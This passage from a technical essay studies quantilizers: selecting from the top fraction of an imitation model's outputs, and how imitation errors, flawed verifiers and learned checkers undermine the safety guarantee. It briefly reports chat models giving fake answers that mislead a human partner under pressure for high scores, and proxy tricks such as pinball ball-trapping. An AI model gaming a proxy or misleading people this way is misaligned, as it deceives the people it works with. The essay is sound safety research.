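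Some of the variety missing from model answers may be noise in human answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses the standard view in survey research that each answer combines a person's stable opinion with random error, so the same person may answer differently on another day. A model that bases its answers too closely on a description of the respondent loses this randomness, along with the differences between people who fit the same description. The paper cites earlier evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces variety, but does not claim that it caused the reduction in the models studied.

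In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), instruction-tuned models answered survey scenarios with less spread than people. Base models are not an easy remedy, because they gave far more invalid answers and their valid ones were less reliable. A model can also be less accurate on unfamiliar questions. *Probable but Not Valid* describes a language model that Kim and Lee fine-tuned on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The model filled in people's missing answers well but did worse on questions that had never been in the survey.

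### Too much probability on unlikely words

Base models also make the opposite error and give too much probability to things people would not write. A language model gives some probability to every word in its vocabulary at every step, so small errors add up over a text. If 0.1 per cent of the probability at each step goes to words that no person would write there, about 18 per cent of 200-word texts will contain at least one such word. If the share is 2 per cent, about 98 per cent of them will, even though any particular wrong word may have a probability of less than one in a million.

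The usual response is to cut off unlikely words before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely words. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to p. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* interprets these methods as attempts to recover a conservative estimate of the true distribution from a model that spreads probability too widely. It notes that cutting off unlikely words has worked better than milder ways of shifting probability towards likely ones.

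That is only indirect evidence of an excess, since readers may prefer predictable text to an accurate sample of human writing. The invalid survey answers are more direct evidence, but some may come from a base model continuing the questionnaire as a document instead of answering it.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) traces the excess to how the models are built. A model computes the probabilities of tens of thousands of words from an internal state with far fewer numbers, so it cannot represent every distribution exactly. The paper argues that the model underestimates each word's probability by at most some factor. This also limits the overestimates, because the probabilities add up to one. If the model underestimates no word's probability by more than 5 per cent of its true value, its overestimates add up to at most 5 percentage points. Any word to which it gives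 more than 5 per cent must then be one that people sometimes write. Words at or below 5 per cent have no such guarantee, and unusual plans and phrases come from these words.

Selecting by a proxy that tracks quality would remove many of these words, as it would other random mistakes. But pressure for high scores can also produce a different kind of error. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly told chat models to think more creatively in the word-list task, the models began to give fake answers that could mislead a human partner.

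### Selecting with an exact check

The harm from these errors depends on the check used to select among outputs. The clearest evidence comes from best-of-many sampling, where the number of samples, N, corresponds to 1/q.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests for the fixes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a chat model for programming, solved 15.9 per cent of the problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. If each attempt had had a 15.9 per cent chance of success on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. For many problems, then, the model must have written correct fixes only rarely or never. Some of the extra successes were fixes the model rarely writes, and they were useful because the tests could identify them.

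An exact check makes the tail ratio zero, because wrong answers never pass. Drawing more samples then only helps, however rare the correct answer is. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly this advantage shrinks when the check makes mistakes. It took 32 answers from a small base model to each of 512 school mathematics questions, then selected among the same answers with checks of different quality:

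| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer at random | 20.9% |
| Most common answer | 45.5% |
| Perfect check | 77.2% |
| Check with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Check with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Check with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Check of the answer's format only | 21.3% |

If 10 per cent of verdicts are flipped, a wrong answer passes one time in ten and a correct one nine times in ten, which gives a tail ratio of 1/9. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then 90 per cent for a question the model gets right half the time, but about 22 per cent for one it gets right once in 32 attempts. The same check is therefore less reliable when correct answers are rarer. Checking the format barely helps, because wrong answers pass about as often as correct ones and the ratio is close to 1.

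*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for the error share in mathematical reasoning, with wrong answers in place of invented actions. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is (1−α)ε/ρ, where α is the model's chance of a correct answer, ε is the chance that a wrong answer passes, and ρ, which replaces q, is the chance that an answer passes. If correct answers always pass and ε is 1 per cent, the share is 3 per cent when one answer in four passes, 9 per cent when one in ten does, 49 per cent when one in fifty does, and 100 per cent when one in a hundred does. The paper also found more false positives among problems that took more attempts to pass, which agrees with the direction of the formula.

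The problems that a model solves only after hundreds of attempts deserve the most suspicion, unless the tests are very good. One faulty test in a hundred would hardly matter for problems that the model usually solves.

### When more samples make the result worse

If a checker only accepts or rejects answers, and the system picks at random among the accepted ones, drawing more samples raises the chance of a correct result towards a limit. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a checker by τ, its chance of accepting a correct answer, and f, its chance of accepting a wrong one. For a model that is right with probability p, the limit is pτ/(pτ + (1−p)f).

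Many systems use a learned checker to score each answer, then submit the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples raises the score an answer needs to win, so the tail ratio can change as the number of samples grows. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers are correct and score 0.9, most wrong answers score 0.5, and one answer in a thousand is wrong but scores 0.99.

| Samples | Correct with an exact check | Correct with the learned checker |
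|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 37% |

With up to about 30 samples, the learned checker is nearly as good as the exact one. After that, the sample probably contains a wrong answer that the learned checker scores too highly, and the result gets worse with every further draw. Above a score of 0.5, the tail ratio is tiny because all the correct answers pass and hardly any wrong ones do. Above 0.9, it is infinite because some wrong answers score that high and no correct ones do. In the Mixtral experiment, the teacher who said nothing was likewise rare under the imitator and overrated by the scorer.

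This also explains why some of a checker's mistakes matter more than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) observes that as the number of samples grows, a checker can safely miss correct answers, but it must be right about those it accepts. If it rejects half of a hundred correct answers, fifty are still left to choose from.

Learned checkers can work well at moderate N. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested one on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. When the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers, choosing the most common answer was wrong 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for the learned checker. Thirty-two samples would also be too few to show a reversal in the worked example.

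*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested learned checkers on questions about videos. When the most common answer was already about as accurate as any choice among the samples could be, adding a checker did not help and sometimes made the results significantly worse. A checker was worth using only when there was room for improvement and the checker was both clearly stronger than the model that generated the answers and from a different model family. A checker from the same family may make the same errors as the generator and give high scores to the wrong answers the generator is most likely to produce.

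## Base distributions that could weaken the link

On some tasks, chat models rarely produce outputs as good as the best human ones, and base models give some probability to things nobody would write. A quantilizer with a small q might therefore do better with a base distribution other than an ordinary language model trained on human text. The argument claims that the best actions are rare in human data, that the imitator's relative error is largest on rare actions, and that its errors score higher than human actions. Each candidate below weakens at least one of these claims.

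### Ranking only recorded actions

A designer can remove the link between imitation errors and high scores by ranking recorded human actions instead of an imitator's outputs and sampling from the top fraction q. Every candidate is then an action a human took, so none of the sampled actions are imitation errors, however flawed the proxy is.

The 1/q ceiling then applies to the demonstrator, though only on average. An action's expected share of independent records equals its true probability, and selection multiplies that share by at most 1/q. With a particular set of records, the quantilizer can still exceed the ceiling. Suppose the demonstrator does something reckless once in a million times. There is a 1 per cent chance that a set of 10,000 records contains it. If it does and the action scores in the top ten, a 0.001-quantilizer will take that action one time in ten, because it chooses from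 the same ten records every time.

Looking up records also fails in a situation that no record covers. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) trains an imitator on the best records so that it can generalize to new situations. The method estimates the value of each action in a log. For each situation, it samples actions from a model of the demonstrator, estimates their values, and sets a threshold at a chosen quantile of those values. It keeps only the recorded actions above the threshold and trains the new imitator on them. With a threshold at the 90th percentile, about 10 per cent of the log remains, and the ideal result is exactly a 0.1-quantilizer on the demonstrator's true distribution.

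They tested this on logs from half-trained programs controlling simulated robots:

| Robot | Plain imitation | Imitating the best whole episodes | Quantile filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 41.9 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| Walking | 68.6 | 73.7 | 83.7 |
| Hopping | 49.9 | 57.5 | 62.8 |

Carey's experiments also ranked whole episodes. Filtering single decisions probably helps because a mediocre episode can contain excellent decisions. The scores come from the best of four settings, which favors methods that have something to tune.

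Imitation errors still affect both the threshold and the new imitator. The threshold depends on samples from a model of the demonstrator. If 2 per cent of those samples are invented actions with very high estimated values, a threshold at the 99th percentile can exceed the value of everything the demonstrator did in that situation, so the filter keeps no records for it. This lowers performance but adds no invented actions. The new imitator can invent actions of its own, though, and it has less data to learn from. If its error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, one term in the performance bound grows as 1/q^1.5, where q is the fraction of records kept. At q = 0.01 that term is 1,000 times as large as without filtering, although Brandfonbrener and colleagues think the bound is often much too pessimistic.

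A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested training a model on both actions and rewards, where the data include rewards, and asking it for an action with a reward in the top 5 per cent of those observed. This makes a quantilizer easy to build, but the model still has to predict what a top action looks like in a new situation, so it can invent one.

### Short menus of familiar actions

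Another approach is to let the agent choose only among actions that people have taken many times. If 10,000 records are spread evenly over 20 actions, each action appears about 500 times, and counting gives its probability to within about 4 per cent of its true value. None of these actions is rare, so the link between rarity and error no longer matters, and none is invented.

Choosing from a small set of actions lowers the quality of the best one. If the scores of human actions are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. The small set also leaves out excellent actions that people seldom take. The first link therefore still holds, but it now limits performance instead of safety.

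Menus also have to fit the situation. Sending a reminder is a routine way to deal with an unpaid invoice but a bad one if the customer has already paid. Counting separately for each situation leaves fewer records per count, while pooling situations brings back the risk of false generalization. Sequences of choices cause a similar problem, because ten choices from menus of 20 allow about 10 trillion combinations, most of which no human has tried. A designer who wants the guarantee to cover whole plans needs a menu of plans or a limit on the total departure from human behavior.

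### Demonstrations where selection will look

A designer who can still collect data can ask for better demonstrators. Strong chess players regularly find moves that beginners almost never find, and the same is probably true of many skills. Suppose an imitator gives invented actions 0.1 per cent of its probability. If the demonstrators find the best action once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about 0.001 to choose it reliably, and invented actions could fill the whole selection. If expert demonstrators find it once in 20, q can be 0.05, and invented actions make up at most 2 per cent of the selection.

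Experts are scarce, and their skill carries risks. Jermyn points out that prompting a model to write as an extremely capable person raises the odds of a bad outcome, such as a biologist inventing something useful that makes engineered pandemics more likely. A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the people it imitates, so it is weaker when they are more likely to cause harm.

The designer can also ask people what they would do in the situations that the agent reaches. One mistake may take an imitator into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. As Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) recount in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, a basic bound on the resulting mistakes is T²ε, where T is the length of an episode and ε is the error rate in the demonstrator's own situations. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that allows ten mistakes per episode.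 Ross and Bagnell (2010) reduced the bound to Tε, or 0.1 mistakes, for tasks where an agent can approximately recover from an error. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, the imitator acts, the demonstrator says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the imitator trains again on the enlarged data.

Later methods save the demonstrator's time. In Zhang and Cho (2017), the imitator asks for help when a second model predicts that its error is above a threshold. The method in Menda and colleagues (2019) also hands control over when several imitators disagree enough. In Hoque and colleagues (2021), the demonstrator stays in charge until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold, which takes more answers in total but interrupts the person less often. All of these experiments used environments that restart. Cohen, Hutter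 and Nanda contrast this with a sales representative writing to a client, where nobody can reset a damaged relationship.

These methods weaken the second link for rare situations, but they do less for rare actions within a situation. One answer from a person is a single draw from that person's distribution, so it gives almost no information about an action they take once in 10,000 times. It might be more efficient to show demonstrators 100 actions the quantilizer selected and ask whether they would ever take them. If people answered correctly, this would estimate the error share to within about five percentage points, whereas counting how often people take a one-in-10,000 action would require about a million demonstrations. But people may say yes to any plan that sounds sensible, including one they would never have produced.

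New data don't always have to come from people. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) studies imitators that practice inside a learned model of the world. A cautious agent collecting data for that model rarely visits uncertain regions near the expert's behavior. Using a separate agent to explore those regions improved imitation and robustness on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. For a quantilizer, such data would improve predictions of an action's outcome, and therefore its score, more than predictions of whether a person would take the action.

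### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's own proposal deals with overestimated probabilities directly. Their imitator is Bayesian, but it acts only with the probability that all its plausible hypotheses support, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. The rule has three steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer sets.
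2. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses assigns to it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, ask the demonstrator to choose the action, and learn from the answer.

In the example of the clerk and the blue envelopes, the two hypotheses have weights of 32/33 and 1/33, so both are kept if α = 0.01. Both predict that the clerk files a white envelope, so the imitator files it. For a blue one, the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives to filing is zero, and the same is true of burning, so the imitator always asks. One answer eliminates the wrong hypothesis. The ordinary Bayesian imitator would burn the letter about 3 per cent of the time.

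The pessimistic imitator underestimates because it gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this can't be higher than the true probability. The true hypothesis drops out only if its weight falls below α, which data from the demonstrator seldom cause. If its starting weight is w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. For example, if w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the true hypothesis has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of never dropping out.

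Using the pessimistic probability restores a quantilizer's ceiling relative to the demonstrator. If an action's pessimistic probability is at most the demonstrator's, dividing it by q gives at most 1/q times the demonstrator's probability. In the five-action example, suppose the imitator's 1.1 per cent for E is the average of two equally weighted hypotheses, which give it 2.2 per cent and zero. The pessimistic probability is then zero, so the quantilizer never takes E. At q = 0.02 it takes D 45 per cent of the time and C 55 per cent. The same rule makes the twins in the theorem about unprecedented events harmless, because the original hypotheses still give the optimizer's inhuman actions little or no probability.

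Cohen and colleagues prove the matching result for KL budgets. Lowering the base probabilities can only increase an agent's divergence from the base, so any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. The agent must be free to decline to act, since the pessimistic probabilities could all be zero. Cohen and colleagues suggest assigning zero utility to an interrupted sequence, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows, and asking a person in the remaining cases.

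The imitator asks less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking is at most |A|(24/w + 12)/α³, where |A| is the number of possible actions. If the probability of asking settled above zero, this sum would be infinite. The bound is very loose, though. They simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants with four yes-or-no features for three demanding clients. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses, 17 possible actions and α = 10^(−14), which give a bound of about 2 × 10^50. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times on average and no client left. Roughly 12,300 of the steps needed a recommendation, so the imitator asked on about 4 per cent of them.

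The small number of actions and the simple hypotheses helped. The bound grows with the number of actions and, once α is set well below w, roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. Collecting demonstrations in advance can raise w considerably, unless most hypotheses make the same predictions about them.

The guarantee about whole sequences of events is also numerically weak. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator, provided the world reacts the same way to both. With ten actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.01 and only 100 steps, their formula guarantees a probability below 1 per cent only if the demonstrator's probability is below one in a number with about 59,000 digits. The guarantee is much stronger for events the demonstrator never causes, because the imitator never causes them either as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set.

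Two assumptions matter most. The list of hypotheses has to include an exact description of the demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic, and the designer has to choose α without knowing w. A smaller α is safer but keeps more hypotheses in play, which leads to more questions.

### Approximations and relatives

When Cohen and colleagues proposed the pessimistic imitator as a base in 2024, nobody knew a practical way to build one, and nobody seems to have found one since. An obvious approximation is to train several imitators and take the lowest probability any of them gives an action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses. Networks trained on the same records may all make the same mistake, so even the lowest probability could be too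 high.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes the closest practical counterpart. Its method uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model gives that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all of them. After R rejections, it gives no answer. Whatever counts as unsafe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models. A quantilizer that selects among these outputs could multiply that risk by a further 1/q.

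The method works only if the safe models agree about likely outputs. The *overlap* of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 20 per cent, the chance of no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9^R, or about 12 per cent after 20 attempts. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir warn that for language models the overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the text. If each extra word cut it by 2 per cent, the overlap for a 200-word answer would be below 2 per cent. The method might then give no answer about 40 per cent of the time even with 100 attempts, and its risk bound would be 100 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir expect more overlap for yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas, which is another argument for short menus.

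Agents can also ask for help without having an imitator. The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen designed defers to a mentor when its prospects look bad, and it also follows mentors at random times to learn from them, which takes up much of its time early on. At step t it starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1−γ)) steps, where γ is its discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the agent would still spend about 70 per cent of its time following mentors around step one million, and about 4 per cent around step one trillion. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) combines a mentor with the assumption that an agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations. That could reduce the number of questions, but safety then depends on judging similarity correctly.

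### Bases that nobody has to imitate

A designer can also specify the base distribution directly. A program that picks uniformly among 1,000 options has no imitation error, because the designer sets its probabilities exactly. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), which analyzes imitation learning with a KL penalty, mentions a uniform reference policy as an alternative to one copied from demonstrations. With a uniform reference, the penalty only rewards randomness and doesn't favor any action.

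A quantilizer on this base still limits the chance of harm. If one of the 1,000 options is harmful, a random choice causes harm 0.1 per cent of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most 10 per cent of the time. But human experience gives no reason to think random actions are safe, and this base loses any protection that comes from people avoiding certain actions. Good actions also become much rarer. Picking characters at random from 26 letters and a space produces a particular 100-character message with a probability of about one in 10^143. Explicit samplers therefore suit small sets of options whose risks the designer already understands.

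Designers can also treat a language model itself as the base distribution. What people would do then no longer matters, only how often the model's outputs cause harm, which testers can measure. If 10,000 test outputs cause no harm, the true rate is probably below 0.03 per cent, so a 0.01-quantilizer's rate is probably below 3 per cent. For the same assurance that the quantilizer's rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would need about 300,000 harmless outputs. In general, a q-quantilizer needs 1/q times as much testing as the base model for the same assurance. Because testers can run a model as often as they like, they can also use methods for estimating rare events that don't work on human demonstrators.

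The guarantee assumes that the test situations resemble those the agent will meet and that testers recognize harm. It also requires a limit on how bad each harm can be, and Jermyn doubts that designers can find useful limits. Another commenter on his post thought the trade-off between filtering and safety mattered less than the danger that the training data were never safe.

Jermyn also thinks the method is uncompetitive. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples provides about ten bits of selection but takes 1,000 times the computation, and he expects a larger model or longer training to be a better use of the money. The same commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that the extra computation is needed only for training. But the second model would then be imitating the selected outputs and would make errors of its own.

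### Spread from small changes in circumstance

One suggestion for giving a quantilizer some choice, even with a very accurate model of one person, was to vary the circumstances slightly and collect the model's predictions. The reasoning was that people often fail to take a good plan only because they didn't happen to think of it, and different random words in their mind might have led them to it.

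Varying the situation and taking only the model's most likely prediction each time could remove the probability that comes from hedging. If a model gives an odd action 1 per cent in every version of a situation, this method would never produce that action. An action gets into the base only if it is the most likely prediction in some version. But the model's errors about those versions may be large, since nobody recorded what the person would have done in them. Varying the wrong thing can also make decisions worse, for example varying the temperature when the question is whether to wear a jacket. No experiment seems to have tested this method. Surveys would be a natural place to start, because researchers can show different people the same options in different orders and compare the results with the model's predictions.

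### Human records that improve

Good actions can also become more common without any change to the imitator, as happened in Go after professionals began to study with superhuman programs. An imitator trained on recent games can therefore suggest strong moves that used to be rare, even at a moderate q. Human players filtered these moves through years of study and play before they became common, and the chance of winning reliably measures their value.

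The process works less well when the proxy is flawed. If people copied a trick that only raises the score, such as trapping the ball in pinball, the trick would become ordinary human behavior and the base would treat it as safe. Faster versions remove the human filter. A commenter proposed one to Jermyn in which a model trains on its own outputs and the user asks only for work that is good by the current standard, so the model's idea of a good result rises over time. Suppose 2 per cent of the outputs are invented at first, each round keeps the better half, and invented outputs are twice as likely as human ones to survive. After five rounds they make up about 40 per cent, even though the selection in each round is mild. Jermyn agreed that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden jump to inhuman behavior, but he thought it quite plausible that a smooth path leads from an average human to a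 dangerous model.

### Comparing the candidates

| Base distribution | What it weakens | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions, sampled directly | High-scoring errors | No better than the record | New situations |
| Recorded actions, filtered and imitated | High-scoring errors | Much less training data | The new imitator's errors |
| Short menus | Errors on rare actions | Rare good actions are missing | Unusual sequences of choices |
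| Stronger demonstrators | Rarity of good actions | Experts are scarce | Tasks that experts do badly |
| Demonstrations in situations the agent reaches | Errors in rare situations | Human time | Rare actions within a situation |
| Pessimistic imitator | Overestimated actions of every kind | Requests for help; no practical version | Whether the hypotheses include the truth |
| Explicit sampler | All imitation error | Good actions become very rare | Whether random actions are safe |
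| Language model tested directly | The need to resemble people | 1/q times as much testing | Untested situations and unnoticed harm |
| Predictions under changed circumstances | Probability from hedging | Untested | Errors about each circumstance |
| Records that absorb machine-found actions | Rarity of good actions | Years of human practice | Tricks that people adopt |

Several of these base distributions only move the problem. An imitator trained on filtered records can make the same kind of error, with less data to learn from. Predictions under changed circumstances replace one hard estimate with many. A model that trains on its own outputs spreads hard selection over several mild rounds. An explicit sampler replaces uncertainty about people with uncertainty about whether random actions are safe. Direct testing also moves the problem, but to something testers can measure.

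Sampling recorded actions, short menus and the pessimistic imitator each keep out invented actions when their assumptions hold, but they lower quality or lead to requests for help. Stronger demonstrators reduce these drawbacks, because a moderate q is then enough. A designer today could combine a short menu drawn from expert records with a moderate q and a person to consult in new situations. This would suit choosing among standard replies to customers much better than planning original research.
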